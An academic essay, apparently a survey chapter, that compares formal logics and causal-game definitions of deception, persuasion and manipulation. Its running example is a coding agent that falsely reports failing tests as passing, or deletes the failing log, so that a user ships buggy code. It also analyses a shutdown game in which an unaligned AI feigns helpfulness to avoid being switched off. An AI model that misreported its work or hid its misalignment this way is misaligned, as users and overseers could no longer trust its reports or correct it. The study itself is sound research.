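When the agent lies, the two theories have the same model. In that model, the tests fail, neither user reruns them, and each believes p both before and after the lie. The theories also have the same reduct, so the same facts have causes in both. Therefore, no condition on what the users believed before and after the lie, or on which facts have a cause, can distinguish the two theories.

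The contented user and the doubtful user differ only when the agent stays silent. If we replace the Message rule with $\neg U_a p \Leftarrow \top$ and work out the models again, the contented user still believes p. The doubtful user reruns the tests and finds that they fail, so the agent's lie kept her in error. Replacing the rule for one event and leaving the others alone is in effect an intervention, and *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning* (Bochman, 2023) shows that structural equation models can be viewed as causal theories of a closely related kind. Comparing the models with and without the lie gives the right answer for these two users, but the wrong answer for the user with the stuck status page, who read and believed the agent's lie but would have been in error without it.

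## Deception as a choice that changes another agent's choice

Comparing what happens with and without a lie requires deciding what the agent does instead of lying. In the stuck status page example, the agent said nothing instead, and the user still made the same mistake. But the agent could also have told her that the tests failed. Logics of agency start from all the options open to an agent when it acts. They count a result as the agent's doing if its choice guaranteed the result and the result was not bound to happen anyway.

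### Seeing to it that something happens

The best-known logic of agency is STIT, short for "sees to it that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* describes STIT models as trees whose points are *moments*. A complete path through the tree is a *history*, one full course of events. An agent's choice rules out some histories but usually can't narrow them to one, because other agents are choosing too.

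When two agents choose at the same moment, a table can show the histories. Suppose the coding agent decides what to report while the user decides whether to open the log. As before, p is the proposition that all the tests pass, but they fail.

| | User leaves the log closed | User opens the log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says the tests passed | She believes p | She doesn't believe p |
| Agent says the tests failed | She doesn't believe p | She doesn't believe p |

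The agent chooses a row, and on the simplest definition, Chellas STIT, it sees to it that φ if φ is true in every cell of that row. If the agent reports the failures, it sees to it that the user doesn't believe p. If it lies, it does not see to it that she believes p, because she might open the log. Without a log, the right-hand column would disappear and the lie would guarantee her belief.

The trouble with this definition is that the tests fail in all four cells, so the agent sees to it that they fail just by sending a message. John Horty and Nuel Belnap's *The deliberative stit* adds a condition. Write □φ for "φ is true in every history through this moment". Then

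$$[a\ \text{dstit}]\varphi \leftrightarrow [a\ \text{cstit}]\varphi \wedge \neg\Box\varphi$$

where "cstit" is the Chellas operator and "dstit" the deliberative one. If φ is true throughout the agent's row but false somewhere in the table, it must be false in some other row. So the agent had another option, and that option would not have guaranteed φ. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, argue that any reasonable concept of action needs this condition, since a result that was coming regardless is not a consequence of what anyone did.

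Deliberative STIT gives the right answer for the user with the stuck status page, as long as the agent could have reported the failures. She believes p if the agent lies or says nothing, but not if it tells her the truth. The lie counts as deception because it guarantees a belief that was avoidable. Silence counts for the same reason, which fits Chisholm and Feehan's view that one can deceive by omission but leaves the agent's message with no special role. If the agent could only lie or stay silent, her belief would be inevitable and the lie would not count, so the verdict depends on which options the modeller gives the agent.

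### How one agent can influence another's choice

Lorini and Sartor prove that in STIT no agent can see to it that another agent deliberately does something, so influence cannot be defined that way. If the agent's choice guaranteed that the user would deliberately ship the code at the next moment, she would ship it in every history still open at that moment. She would then have no alternative, so by definition she would not be shipping it deliberately.

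Their solution uses preferences. One agent influences another to do something if, after the first agent's choice, every *rational* choice by the second leads to that action, although other choices remain open. In their example, two people choose in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, the second could still eat the pear but will eat the banana. The first person changes the available options here, but a deceiver can leave the options as they are and change what the other person believes about them.

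### Knowledge, belief and value

*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* combines these elements. In its models, a history is an infinite sequence of joint actions, each specifying what every agent does at one step. The logic names actions, such as "suggest" and "hide", whereas ordinary STIT describes an action only by its result.

Knowledge comes in two forms. What an agent knows before choosing, $K_i\varphi$, has to hold whichever option it takes. What it knows after choosing can depend on the option:

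$$K_i^{post}\varphi = \bigwedge_{x}\big(\text{choose}(x)\rightarrow K_i(\text{choose}(x)\rightarrow\varphi)\big)$$

Before the coding agent decides what to report, it may know that the user will believe p if it tells her p. It doesn't yet know that she will believe p, because it could still tell her the truth. Once it has decided to lie, it knows that she will believe p.

For belief, each agent regards some of the histories it can't rule out as plausible, and believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones:

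$$B_i\varphi = K_i(\text{plaus}_i\rightarrow\varphi)$$

Suppose that, before the message arrives, the user can't rule out three histories: the tests pass and the agent says so, they fail and the agent says so, or they fail and the agent says they passed. She finds only the two honest histories plausible. When the message says that the tests passed, it rules out the honest report of failure, so the only plausible history left is the one in which they passed, and she believes p. Her gullibility is here a belief that the agent reports honestly, whereas in the causal theory it was a rule that the modeller wrote about her. The agent can be right or wrong about whether she has this belief.

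If the user was instead certain that the tests would fail and that the agent would say so, the message eliminates the only history she found plausible. The logic then makes all the remaining histories plausible, so she stops believing that the tests failed but doesn't come to believe that they passed. Either way, she can't wrongly believe that she *knows* the tests passed, since the logic contains all three principles that rule this out.

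The logic also assigns each agent one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes. A history is good for the agent if the agent gets what it likes and avoids what it dislikes, bad if it does neither, and neutral if it does only one. An *optimistic* agent takes an option whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other option. A *pessimistic* agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead.

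With X for "at the next step", and $[j\ \text{rstit}]\varphi$ for "if j chooses rationally, j sees to it that φ", the main definitions are

$$\text{Persuades}(i,j,\varphi) = K_i^{post}[i\ \text{dstit}]\,X B_j\varphi$$

$$\text{Influences}(i,j,\varphi) = K_i^{post}[i\ \text{dstit}]\,X[j\ \text{rstit}]\varphi$$

$$\text{Deceives}(i,j,\varphi) = \text{Persuades}(i,j,\varphi)\wedge B_i X\neg\varphi$$

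Persuading someone means knowingly seeing to it that they will believe something, and deceiving them means doing this while thinking that what they will believe is false. Influencing someone means knowingly seeing to it that they will make a particular choice.

### The bot, John and Ann

Bonnet and colleagues apply the definitions to the case of John, a man with back pain who is reading medical websites. A bot tells him that a certain drug will remove all his pain and never cause dependency, although the bot knows the drug is addictive. John believes the message and takes the drug.

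The derivation depends on John's beliefs. The bot knows that if it recommends the drug, John will believe that taking it will end his pain and won't make him an addict. He considers a history good if he has neither pain nor an addiction in it. After reading the message, he thinks taking the drug is the only option that can turn out well, and because he is an optimist, he takes it. The bot knew all this, so it influenced him by persuading him. It also knew that what he came to believe was false, so it deceived him. John is wrong about a causal law, namely what the drug does, but the logic treats his belief about it like any other belief about the future.

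The deception is *malevolent* because the bot also believes that the false belief will be bad for John. It would be *benevolent* if the bot thought the belief would be good for him, as when an atheist philosopher tells people they will go to heaven if they behave well.

John's wife Ann then finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet. His only option now is to do nothing, and an agent's only option is always rational, so by the definition Ann influences him not to take the drug. Bonnet and colleagues call this *regimentation*. She has not persuaded him of anything, and he may still think the pills are harmless. Lorini and Sartor would not call this influence, because they require the other person to have an alternative. Their requirement seems better here, since John hasn't decided against taking the pills if he just finds them gone.

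The premise that the bot knows it will recommend the drug undermines the derivation if taken literally. The premise uses knowledge before choosing, which has to hold whatever the bot chooses, and the logic requires agents to consider each of their options possible. The bot therefore has no option except to recommend the drug, and an agent with only one option can't deliberately see to anything. The repair is to use knowledge after choosing, and to have John notice the recommendation only after the bot has made it.

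It is also odd to make John an optimist. Suppose he already thinks the drug will work but finds it plausible both that it is harmless and that it is addictive. An optimist takes it anyway, because it might leave him free of pain and addiction, while doing nothing certainly leaves him in pain. The bot's lie about addiction therefore does not change his choice. It would change a pessimist's choice, because he would refuse the drug until the bot assured him that it was safe. This comparison relies on the example's further premise that addiction is bad for John whatever else happens, because the three-valued scale alone would rate being addicted but free of pain as neutral.

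### Which acts the definition counts as deception

The formula for deception handles several of the earlier cases well. The palter about the login tests counts as deception, because the formula doesn't refer to what the agent said. The cut-off report doesn't count, because the agent didn't know the report would mislead the user.

However, the formula does not require φ to be false. A would-be liar whose tests actually pass therefore counts as having deceived the user, even though the user believes the truth. Adding $X\neg\varphi$ to the definition would fix this.

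Bonnet and colleagues define bluffing separately, as *persuasion by smooth-talking*, in which the speaker persuades someone of φ while knowing neither φ nor its negation. They have in mind a journalist who spreads a story without any idea whether it is true. But an agent that opens the wrong log and sincerely reports that failed tests passed doesn't know whether they passed either, because its belief is false, so the definition classes an honest mistake as smooth-talking. The definition should refer to belief instead of knowledge.

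The demand for a guarantee is harder to fix. In the table above, the agent doesn't see to it that the user believes p, because she might open the log. If she leaves it closed, believes the lie and ships the code, then by the definition the agent still hasn't persuaded her of anything, so it hasn't deceived her. Most real deception is like this, since a liar can rarely be certain that nobody will check. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses games that include chance, and assigns responsibility based on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This removes the need for a guarantee but brings back the problem of backup causes.

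### What the agents have to know about each other's acts

The logic can describe a false belief but not an act that the target never discovers. After each step it discards, for every agent, all the histories in which anyone acted differently, so everyone knows what everyone else has just done. It can still describe the bot's lie, because John sees the message and is wrong only about the drug. It can't describe a coding agent that deletes the failing log and hides the deletion from the user. One could place the deletion before the model's first step and leave the user unsure whether it had happened, but then it would no longer be one of the agent's choices.

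The logic also assumes that an agent with an option knows it has it, and its rules for knowledge imply that an agent without the option knows it lacks it. So even if the deletion could be secret, the user would know that she could no longer read the log. A modeller can avoid this by treating options as attempts. The user can always click on the log, but clicking shows her the results only if the file still exists.

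Attempts also help with the assumption that no agent's choice can remove another's option at the same moment. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) and Lorini and Sartor make this assumption too. Under it, if the agent can delete the log at the same moment that the user can open it, the model must include a history in which both succeed. This problem does not arise with Ann, because she hides the pills before John reaches for them.

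Only influence depends on the assumption that agents are rational. For example, a user may believe the false report but rerun the tests out of habit. The agent has deceived her, but her reaction doesn't fit a model in which she ships whatever she believes is sound. People who act by habit, or who weigh likely outcomes against unlikely ones, are neither optimists nor pessimists in this sense. The definition of deception still applies to them, but predictions about what they will do next may fail.

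### Influence that the target doesn't notice

All the STIT definitions so far count every avoidable result that an agent's choice guarantees as deliberate. In *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, Leturc and Bonnet (2020) give the counterexample of a driver who crashes his car to claim the insurance and kills somebody on the road. He crashed the car deliberately but didn't kill anyone deliberately, although his choice guaranteed the death and he could have avoided it. Also requiring knowledge, as the definition of persuasion does, excludes the death only if he didn't foresee it. Even with that requirement, a coding agent that writes an accurate report, knowing that a hurried user will misread it, would still count as deceiving her.

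Leturc and Bonnet therefore use two "brings it about that" (BIAT) operators. $E_i\varphi$ covers all effects of i's actions, including side effects, while $E^d_i\varphi$ covers only those i brings about deliberately. The model lists each agent's deliberate effects separately, so a consequence of a deliberate effect is not automatically listed as deliberate. The crash can then be deliberate without the death being deliberate, provided that the model includes a situation with the crash and no death. But the modeller has to supply the list, so the logic doesn't explain what makes an effect deliberate. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* also has a separate operator for intention, whereas causal games define intention by an agent's behaviour.

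To manipulate someone, on this account, is deliberately to use them while making sure that they don't notice. Leaving out a clause for whatever else the manipulator is trying to do, one form is

$$E^d_i\big(E_j\varphi\wedge\neg K_j E^d_i E_j\varphi\big)$$

Agent i manipulates agent j when i deliberately brings it about that j does φ and j doesn't know that i did so deliberately. For example, an online seller tells a customer that he can trust the quality of a product and is free to check it himself. In one situation, the seller is building trust to get the customer to buy. In another, the customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller had no such plan. The customer can't tell the two situations apart, so the seller manipulates him in the first.

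This logic can describe a hidden act, because two situations can look the same to the customer even though the seller is acting differently in each. Manipulation in this sense need not involve a false belief, since the product may be excellent. Leturc and Bonnet separately define a *credible lie* as deliberately making someone believe φ and not know that the liar believes the opposite. A coding agent that hides the failures so that the user will ship both tells her a credible lie and manipulates her. Leturc and Bonnet also prove that anyone who deliberately acts through another person brings about the result themselves, so the agent shares responsibility for the release.

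Secrecy may be too strict a requirement. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* points out that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. For example, someone may know that a relative is making them feel guilty and give in anyway. Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion, by contrast, is too broad. It requires the victim to know about the influence, as a person facing a robber's gun does, but includes nothing about pressure, so an advertiser who makes sure customers know an advertisement is meant to sell them something would be coercing those who buy. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) keeps concealment as a condition of manipulation, along with intent and a change of belief, and tracks how beliefs change over a conversation.

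### Games built from causal models

Another approach, from *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025), turns a structural causal model into a branching game. Some variables are treated as decisions, which the agents make in causal order. At each decision, the agent may pick any value regardless of the variable's structural equation, which amounts to an intervention. The remaining variables follow their equations.

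For the stuck status page, let Report be 1 if the agent says the tests passed and 0 if it says nothing, and let Page be 1 if the user looks at the page:

- Page = 1 − Report
- Belief = the larger of Report and Page

If Report and Page are the decisions, the game has four endings. A *but-for cause* of an outcome is a choice without which the outcome would not have happened. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a choice is a but-for cause exactly when the agents making it had a strategy to prevent the outcome while everyone else followed their equations. The agent's lie is not a but-for cause of the belief here, since silence would have led to the same belief.

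They also use a more refined definition of cause, from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows holding other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. When the agent lied, the user didn't look at the page. Holding Page at 0 and changing Report to 0 makes Belief fall to 0, so the lie did cause her belief. In the game, the agent and the user *together* could have prevented the belief, the agent by staying silent and the user by not looking.

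This definition also distinguishes the two users who already believed p. It counts the lie as a cause of the doubtful user's belief, because silence would have led her to rerun the tests, but it doesn't count the lie alone as a cause of the contented user's belief. However, applying the refined test requires already knowing which variables to hold fixed, and Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that one can't in general use their game to find them.

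Their account has no operator for knowledge or belief. They build each game for a single known set of outside conditions and leave a version with uncertain agents to future work. An agent's strategy can depend on the full state of the game, including facts the agent cannot observe. If we add the user's decision to ship, she can prevent the buggy release by not shipping, so her choice is a but-for cause of it. In the original example, without the status page, the agent's lie is also a but-for cause of the release. Both choices have the same causal status in the game, although only the agent knew that the tests had failed.

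## Deception defined by behaviour in a causal game

Ward and colleagues use games that include what each agent observes and what it stands to gain, unlike those of Kerkhove and colleagues. They infer what an agent believes and intends from how it would act if the game were slightly different. Their definitions deliberately rely on observable behaviour rather than inner states.

### Payoffs and observations

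A *structural causal game* is a causal graph with three types of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are what the agents choose, and utility variables are their payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. An agent's *policy* specifies what it will do for each possible observation, and each agent picks a policy to maximise its expected payoff. A *setting* assigns a value to every chance variable. Together, the setting and the agents' policies determine all the other variables. Lewis Hammond and colleagues developed the framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

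Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game. A signaller knows whether it is strong or weak, but the target doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. Changing the labels turns this into a game between the coding agent and the user.

| War game | Test report |
|---|---|
| The signaller is strong with probability 0.9, otherwise weak | The tests pass with probability 0.9, otherwise fail |
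| It defends or retreats | The agent reports a pass or a failure |
| The target holds off or attacks | The user ships the code or holds it back |
| The signaller gets 2 if the target holds off | The agent gets 2 if the user ships |
| It gets 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak | It gets 1 for an accurate report |
| The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one | The user gets 1 for holding back buggy code or shipping sound code |

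So the agent would rather report accurately, but it cares twice as much about getting the code shipped.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. In one equilibrium of this game, the agent always reports a pass and the user ships unless the agent reports a failure. When the tests fail, the agent gets 2 for reporting a pass and would get only 1 for admitting the failure, since the user would then hold the code back. Even if the user knows that the agent always reports a pass, and so learns nothing from the report, she still ships because nine builds in ten are sound. If fewer than half were sound, she would hold the code back even after a reported pass, and the agent would gain nothing by lying.

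The user gets 0.9 on average at this equilibrium and would get 1 if the agent were honest. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, prove more generally that in two-player games, if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, no policy is better for the target than a truthful one.

### Knowledge as an added link

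Suppose we want to say what the user would do if she knew whether the tests passed. In the logics discussed so far, we would write a formula with the knowledge operator K. In a causal game, we draw an arrow from the test results to her decision and let her choose her policy again. Nothing else in the game's description has to change, because a game doesn't specify how an agent decides until the agent has picked a policy.

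The new arrow cannot start from anything that depends on the decision, since that would create a loop. John, the man with back pain, cannot observe whether he will become addicted before he decides whether to take the drug. To describe John's mistake, a modeller has to add a chance variable for whether the drug is addictive and draw the arrow from that variable.

The 2022 paper uses these links to define an *incentive to deceive* without mentioning belief or intention. It illustrates the definition with a shutdown game. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and a human decides whether to shut it down without knowing which it is. An aligned system gets 1 for helping humans and loses 1 for not helping them, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned system. Either kind of system also gets 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down.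 The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and otherwise loses 1.

At one equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it didn't. An unaligned system gets 9 this way, compared with −9 if it showed what it was. The definition then asks three questions:

- Does the system influence the human's decision? It does, because if it helped only when aligned, she would shut it down half the time.
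- Would that influence disappear if she could observe whether the system was aligned? It would, because she would then shut down exactly the unaligned systems, whatever they did.
- Does she act differently from how she would with that observation? She does, because she now leaves the unaligned ones running.

Since the answer to all three is yes, the system has an incentive to deceive her about whether it is aligned.

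This definition is very broad. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system predicts where a diamond is, and its most accurate prediction is a set of coordinates that no human can interpret. The system is rewarded only for accuracy and gains nothing if the human wrongly thinks the diamond is in the vault. By this definition, it still has an incentive to deceive her, as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. Ward and colleagues see advantages in this breadth, because a guarantee that a system has no such incentive would rule out many sorts of deception. But they note that many philosophers consider deception intentional, and they left intention to later work.

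### Belief as acting on a proposition

The 2023 definitions add belief and intention. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. Write $D$ for what the agent does, $D^{\varphi}$ for what it would do if it observed that φ was true, and $D^{\neg\varphi}$ for what it would do if it observed that φ was false. Then the agent believes φ when

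$$D = D^{\varphi} \quad\text{and}\quad D \neq D^{\neg\varphi}$$

At the equilibrium of the test-report game, the user ships. She would also ship if she knew the tests had passed, but not if she knew they had failed. So she believes p, and her belief is false when the tests fail.

Philosophers call this attitude *acceptance* and distinguish it from belief. A user who privately doubts that a build is sound may still accept that it is and ship it to meet today's deadline. Ward and colleagues deliberately treat acceptance and belief as the same.

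The second condition means that an agent has beliefs only about things that could change what it does. A user who ships regardless of the test results has no belief about them. A colleague who reads the false report but has no say in the release also has no belief about them, although she is just as misinformed. The definition also requires φ to be a combination of statements about the values of variables, so it can't directly describe the crime boss who wants an informant to believe that the boss believes something.

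### Intention as a reason for acting

The definition of intention goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that outcome. For example, a driver crashes his car for the insurance money and kills someone. He would not have crashed if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have crashed if the victim had been about to die anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to kill anyone.

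This simple test fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be worth it to him. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. By the simple test, he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow several variables to be fixed together, and look for a minimal set that removes the agent's reason to act. Adapted to policies, the condition is

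$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the *reference policy* we compare it to, and $U$ is the agent's payoff. The agent intends to influence the variables in $Y$ if $\hat{\pi}$ would be at least as good for the agent as $\pi$ once those variables had the values that $\pi$ gives them, and if no smaller subset of $Y$ would be enough.

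For the test-report game, we compare always reporting a pass with reporting honestly. If the user ships only when the agent reports a pass, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{Always pass:}\quad 0.9\times 3 + 0.1\times 2 = 2.9$$

$$\text{Honest:}\quad 0.9\times 3 + 0.1\times 1 = 2.8$$

If we fix the user's decision so that she always ships, always reporting a pass still gives the agent 2.9. Honest reporting now gives it 3 in every setting, because its code ships and its report is accurate.

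| | User ships only if the agent reports a pass | User always ships |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always reports a pass | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Agent reports honestly | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The agent would report honestly if the code were going to ship anyway. It reported a pass whatever it saw in order to get the user to ship, so by this definition it intends to influence her decision.

What an agent intends can depend on the reference policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1 and pays 1 in overhead. He chooses a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8 to him, over one with 2 schools and 5 clinics. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. He therefore intends to support schools but not clinics when the reference is the other programme. He intends to support both when the reference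 is doing nothing, since neither the schools nor the clinics alone would be worth 8 to him.

The coding agent's intention also depends on this choice. If we compare its policy with always reporting a failure, the agent doesn't count as intending to influence the user's decision. Even if she always shipped, always reporting a failure would give only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is less than 2.9. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses the honest policy as the reference, which seems right for a definition of deception, since we want to know what the agent gained by not being honest.

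### The definition of deception

Ward and colleagues combine these parts. Agent S deceives agent T about φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

At the equilibrium, when the tests fail, the agent intends the user to ship, and she falsely believes that they passed. The agent doesn't believe they passed, because it would have said they passed even if it knew they had failed. All three conditions hold, so the agent deceives her. When the tests pass, it sends the same message for the same reason but doesn't deceive her, because her belief is true.

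This definition excludes the system that predicts where the diamond is, because nothing the human does affects its payoff, but it includes another of the 2022 paper's examples. An AI system in a nuclear command centre wants to prevent a launch. It decides whether an intelligence report will reach a human, but it can't read the report. Without the report, the human acts on how likely an attack is. If an incoming attack is unlikely, the system withholds the report and she doesn't launch. Suppose the report would have warned of an attack. The system intends her not to launch, and she falsely accepts that no attack is coming. The system has no belief about whether one is coming, since it would withhold the report even if it knew of the attack, so by this definition it has deceived her about something it didn't know. An agent that deletes a test log without opening it may deceive in the same way.

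### Mistakes and noise

Ward and colleagues test the definition on the tennis umpire and the submarines. The umpire's view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate. Suppose the ball is out but looks in, and he calls it in. He would make the same call if he knew the ball was in, and the opposite call if he knew it was out. So he believes it was in, the third condition fails, and he hasn't deceived the player. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that opens yesterday's log by mistake and honestly reports what it read hasn't deceived its user.

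The submarine case is harder. When noise garbles the true signal about the minefield, the receiving submarine has a false belief that the signaller doesn't share, so whether this counts as deception depends entirely on the first condition. Ward and colleagues say that the signaller intends to influence the other submarine's decision but not to cause its false belief. They rely on the rule that an agent intends the *best* possible outcome of a variable it influences. This rule also comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who use it to explain why a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death.

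In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, however, "best" means best on average, before anyone knows where the mines are. Suppose the mines are in the east with probability 0.7 and in the west with probability 0.3. On average it is better for the other submarine to go west, so by this rule the signaller intends it to go west. Now suppose the mines are actually in the west. The signaller reports this truthfully, but the message arrives as "east", so the other submarine goes west and hits them. All three conditions hold, so the definition counts an honest signaller as a deceiver. To get the verdict Ward and colleagues want, "best" has to mean best given where the mines really are.

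*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by fixing variables only in some settings and looking for a minimal set of variables and settings that would make the reference policy as good as the agent's own. For an honest signaller, fixing the decision that sends a submarine into the mines could never make an alternative policy look better. The minimal set therefore excludes the settings with harmful noise, and the signaller doesn't intend what happens in them. The paper's own example is a spy with the opposite goal, who sends false signals to lead submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to choose the minefield, the spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

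In the coding agent's case, the settings in which the tests pass don't count, because an honest agent would also have reported a pass and the user would have shipped. The agent's dishonest policy changes her decision only when the tests fail, by getting her to ship code she would otherwise have held back.

Defining intention relative to a setting also adds a causal link that the three conditions lack. Suppose the user sometimes doesn't read the report because a colleague has already convinced her that the tests passed. The agent still intends to influence her decision in general, and she has a false belief that the agent doesn't share, so under the 2023 conditions it has deceived her with a report she never read. This isn't deception under the 2024 definition, because the report makes no difference in that setting and so the agent doesn't intend her to ship there. Ward and colleagues prove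 that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. But that model could be wrong. If the agent doesn't know about the colleague, we still need to use an accurate model to check whether the report caused her belief.

The change also affects an agent that always reports a pass but has opened yesterday's clean log by mistake. It believes, at least in the ordinary sense, that the tests passed, but it would have reported a pass anyway. Under the behavioural definition, it therefore has no belief about the tests, and by the 2023 conditions it deceives the user. Under the 2024 definition, it doesn't intend her to ship in this setting, because an honest agent that had read the same log would have sent the same message.

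### Inferring intention by changing the situation

Applying these definitions of intention requires knowing the agent's payoffs and its model of the world, which are hard to find out for a trained AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts the same way. If its policy changes, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and abandons the reference policy only for a strictly higher payoff.

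They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with the coin in many places, did change course for the coin, so by the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin.

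They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" and had the user ask what to eat for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana in the question, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. By the definition, it intended to make the user say "banana".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user. Or it may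 have understood the instructions all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to being harmless than to being helpful. The observer wanted to change one fact about the world but could do so only by changing the prompt, which may affect a language model in other ways.

### Where acceptance differs from belief

The definition of belief does not capture how confident the agent is. In the test-report game, the user ships whenever she thinks a pass is more likely than not, so any probability above one half counts as believing that the tests passed. In the shutdown game, the human accepts that the system is aligned even when she gives this a probability of exactly one half, at which shutting it down would be just as good for her.

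The threshold also depends on the stakes. Suppose the user would lose 99 by shipping buggy code and 1 by holding back sound code. She will ship only if she is at least 99 per cent sure that the code is sound. If she is 95 per cent sure that the tests passed, she holds the code back. She would do the same if she knew they had failed, but would ship it if she knew they had passed. By the definition, she believes that the tests *failed*, although she thinks this only 5 per cent likely.

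She cannot suspend judgement here because she has only two options. Suppose instead that her original payoffs apply and that she can also rerun the tests, which lowers her payoff by 0.2. She will ship the code if she thinks a pass at least 80 per cent likely, hold it back if she thinks a pass at most 20 per cent likely, and otherwise rerun the tests. If she reruns them, she is acting neither as though they passed nor as though they failed, so she has no belief about whether they passed. A person's beliefs, in this sense, therefore depend partly on which options the modeller includes.

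Ward and colleagues reply that acceptance is the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. The coding agent gains when the user ships, however sure she feels. If she has shipped the bug, it doesn't help her to have been only 60 per cent convinced. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict what an agent might learn to do, or to measure the harm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a graded measure of belief may capture deception more precisely than an all-or-nothing one, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

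The reply works less well when the agent changes what the user does without misinforming her. Suppose only four builds in ten are sound, and the agent openly offers her a discount worth 0.5 if she ships, whatever the test results. Shipping is now worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 to her and holding back is worth 0.6, so she ships. If she knew the tests had failed, she would still hold the code back, since that would give her 1 instead of 0.5. The definition therefore counts her as believing that they passed. When they fail, all three conditions for deception hold, although the agent has said nothing false and she knows the exact odds.

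One repair is to add a variable for how likely she thinks a pass is, and require the agent to intend to change it. The definition of intention already covers means as well as ends. In one of the 2024 examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off first. With the added variable, the lying agent would intend her false belief as a means of getting the code shipped, while the agent offering the discount would not. But the modeller would have to represent her state of mind, which the behavioural account was designed to avoid.

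The economist Joel Sobel accepts that drawback. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message as deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. When there are only two possibilities, this means the other message would have made the true one seem more likely. After a false report of a pass, the user thinks a failure is 10 per cent likely. If she rationally holds the code back after a report of failure, she must then think a failure is at least 50 per cent likely. The report of a pass is therefore deceptive when the tests fail, even though her equilibrium beliefs are statistically correct. The discount is not deceptive, since it leaves her beliefs unchanged. Sobel doesn't require the sender to have any intention, but he says that deception, unlike lying, requires a "theory of mind", a model of how the audience will interpret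 what it hears.

The behavioural definition also gives an odd account of what the deceiver believes. An agent that has read the failing log but always reports a pass doesn't act on what it read, so by this definition it believes neither that the tests passed nor that they failed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a signaller that doesn't believe it is weak, even though it has observed its own weakness. By van Ditmarsch's definitions of lying and bluffing, this turns a plain lie into a bluff. With only two possible messages, an agent could lie about a failure only if it would also have reported a failure when the tests passed.

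The mistake doesn't change whether the agent counts as deceptive under Carson's definition, but it would not count as deceptive under the traditional one, which requires it to believe that p is false. A richer model can sometimes recover the missing belief. If the agent deletes the log when the tests fail and keeps it when they pass, and the model includes this choice, then its behaviour as a whole does depend on the result. By deleting the log, it acts as though it knew that the tests had failed, so its report of a pass is again a lie.

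## Can these logics say what an agent would know if someone had acted differently?

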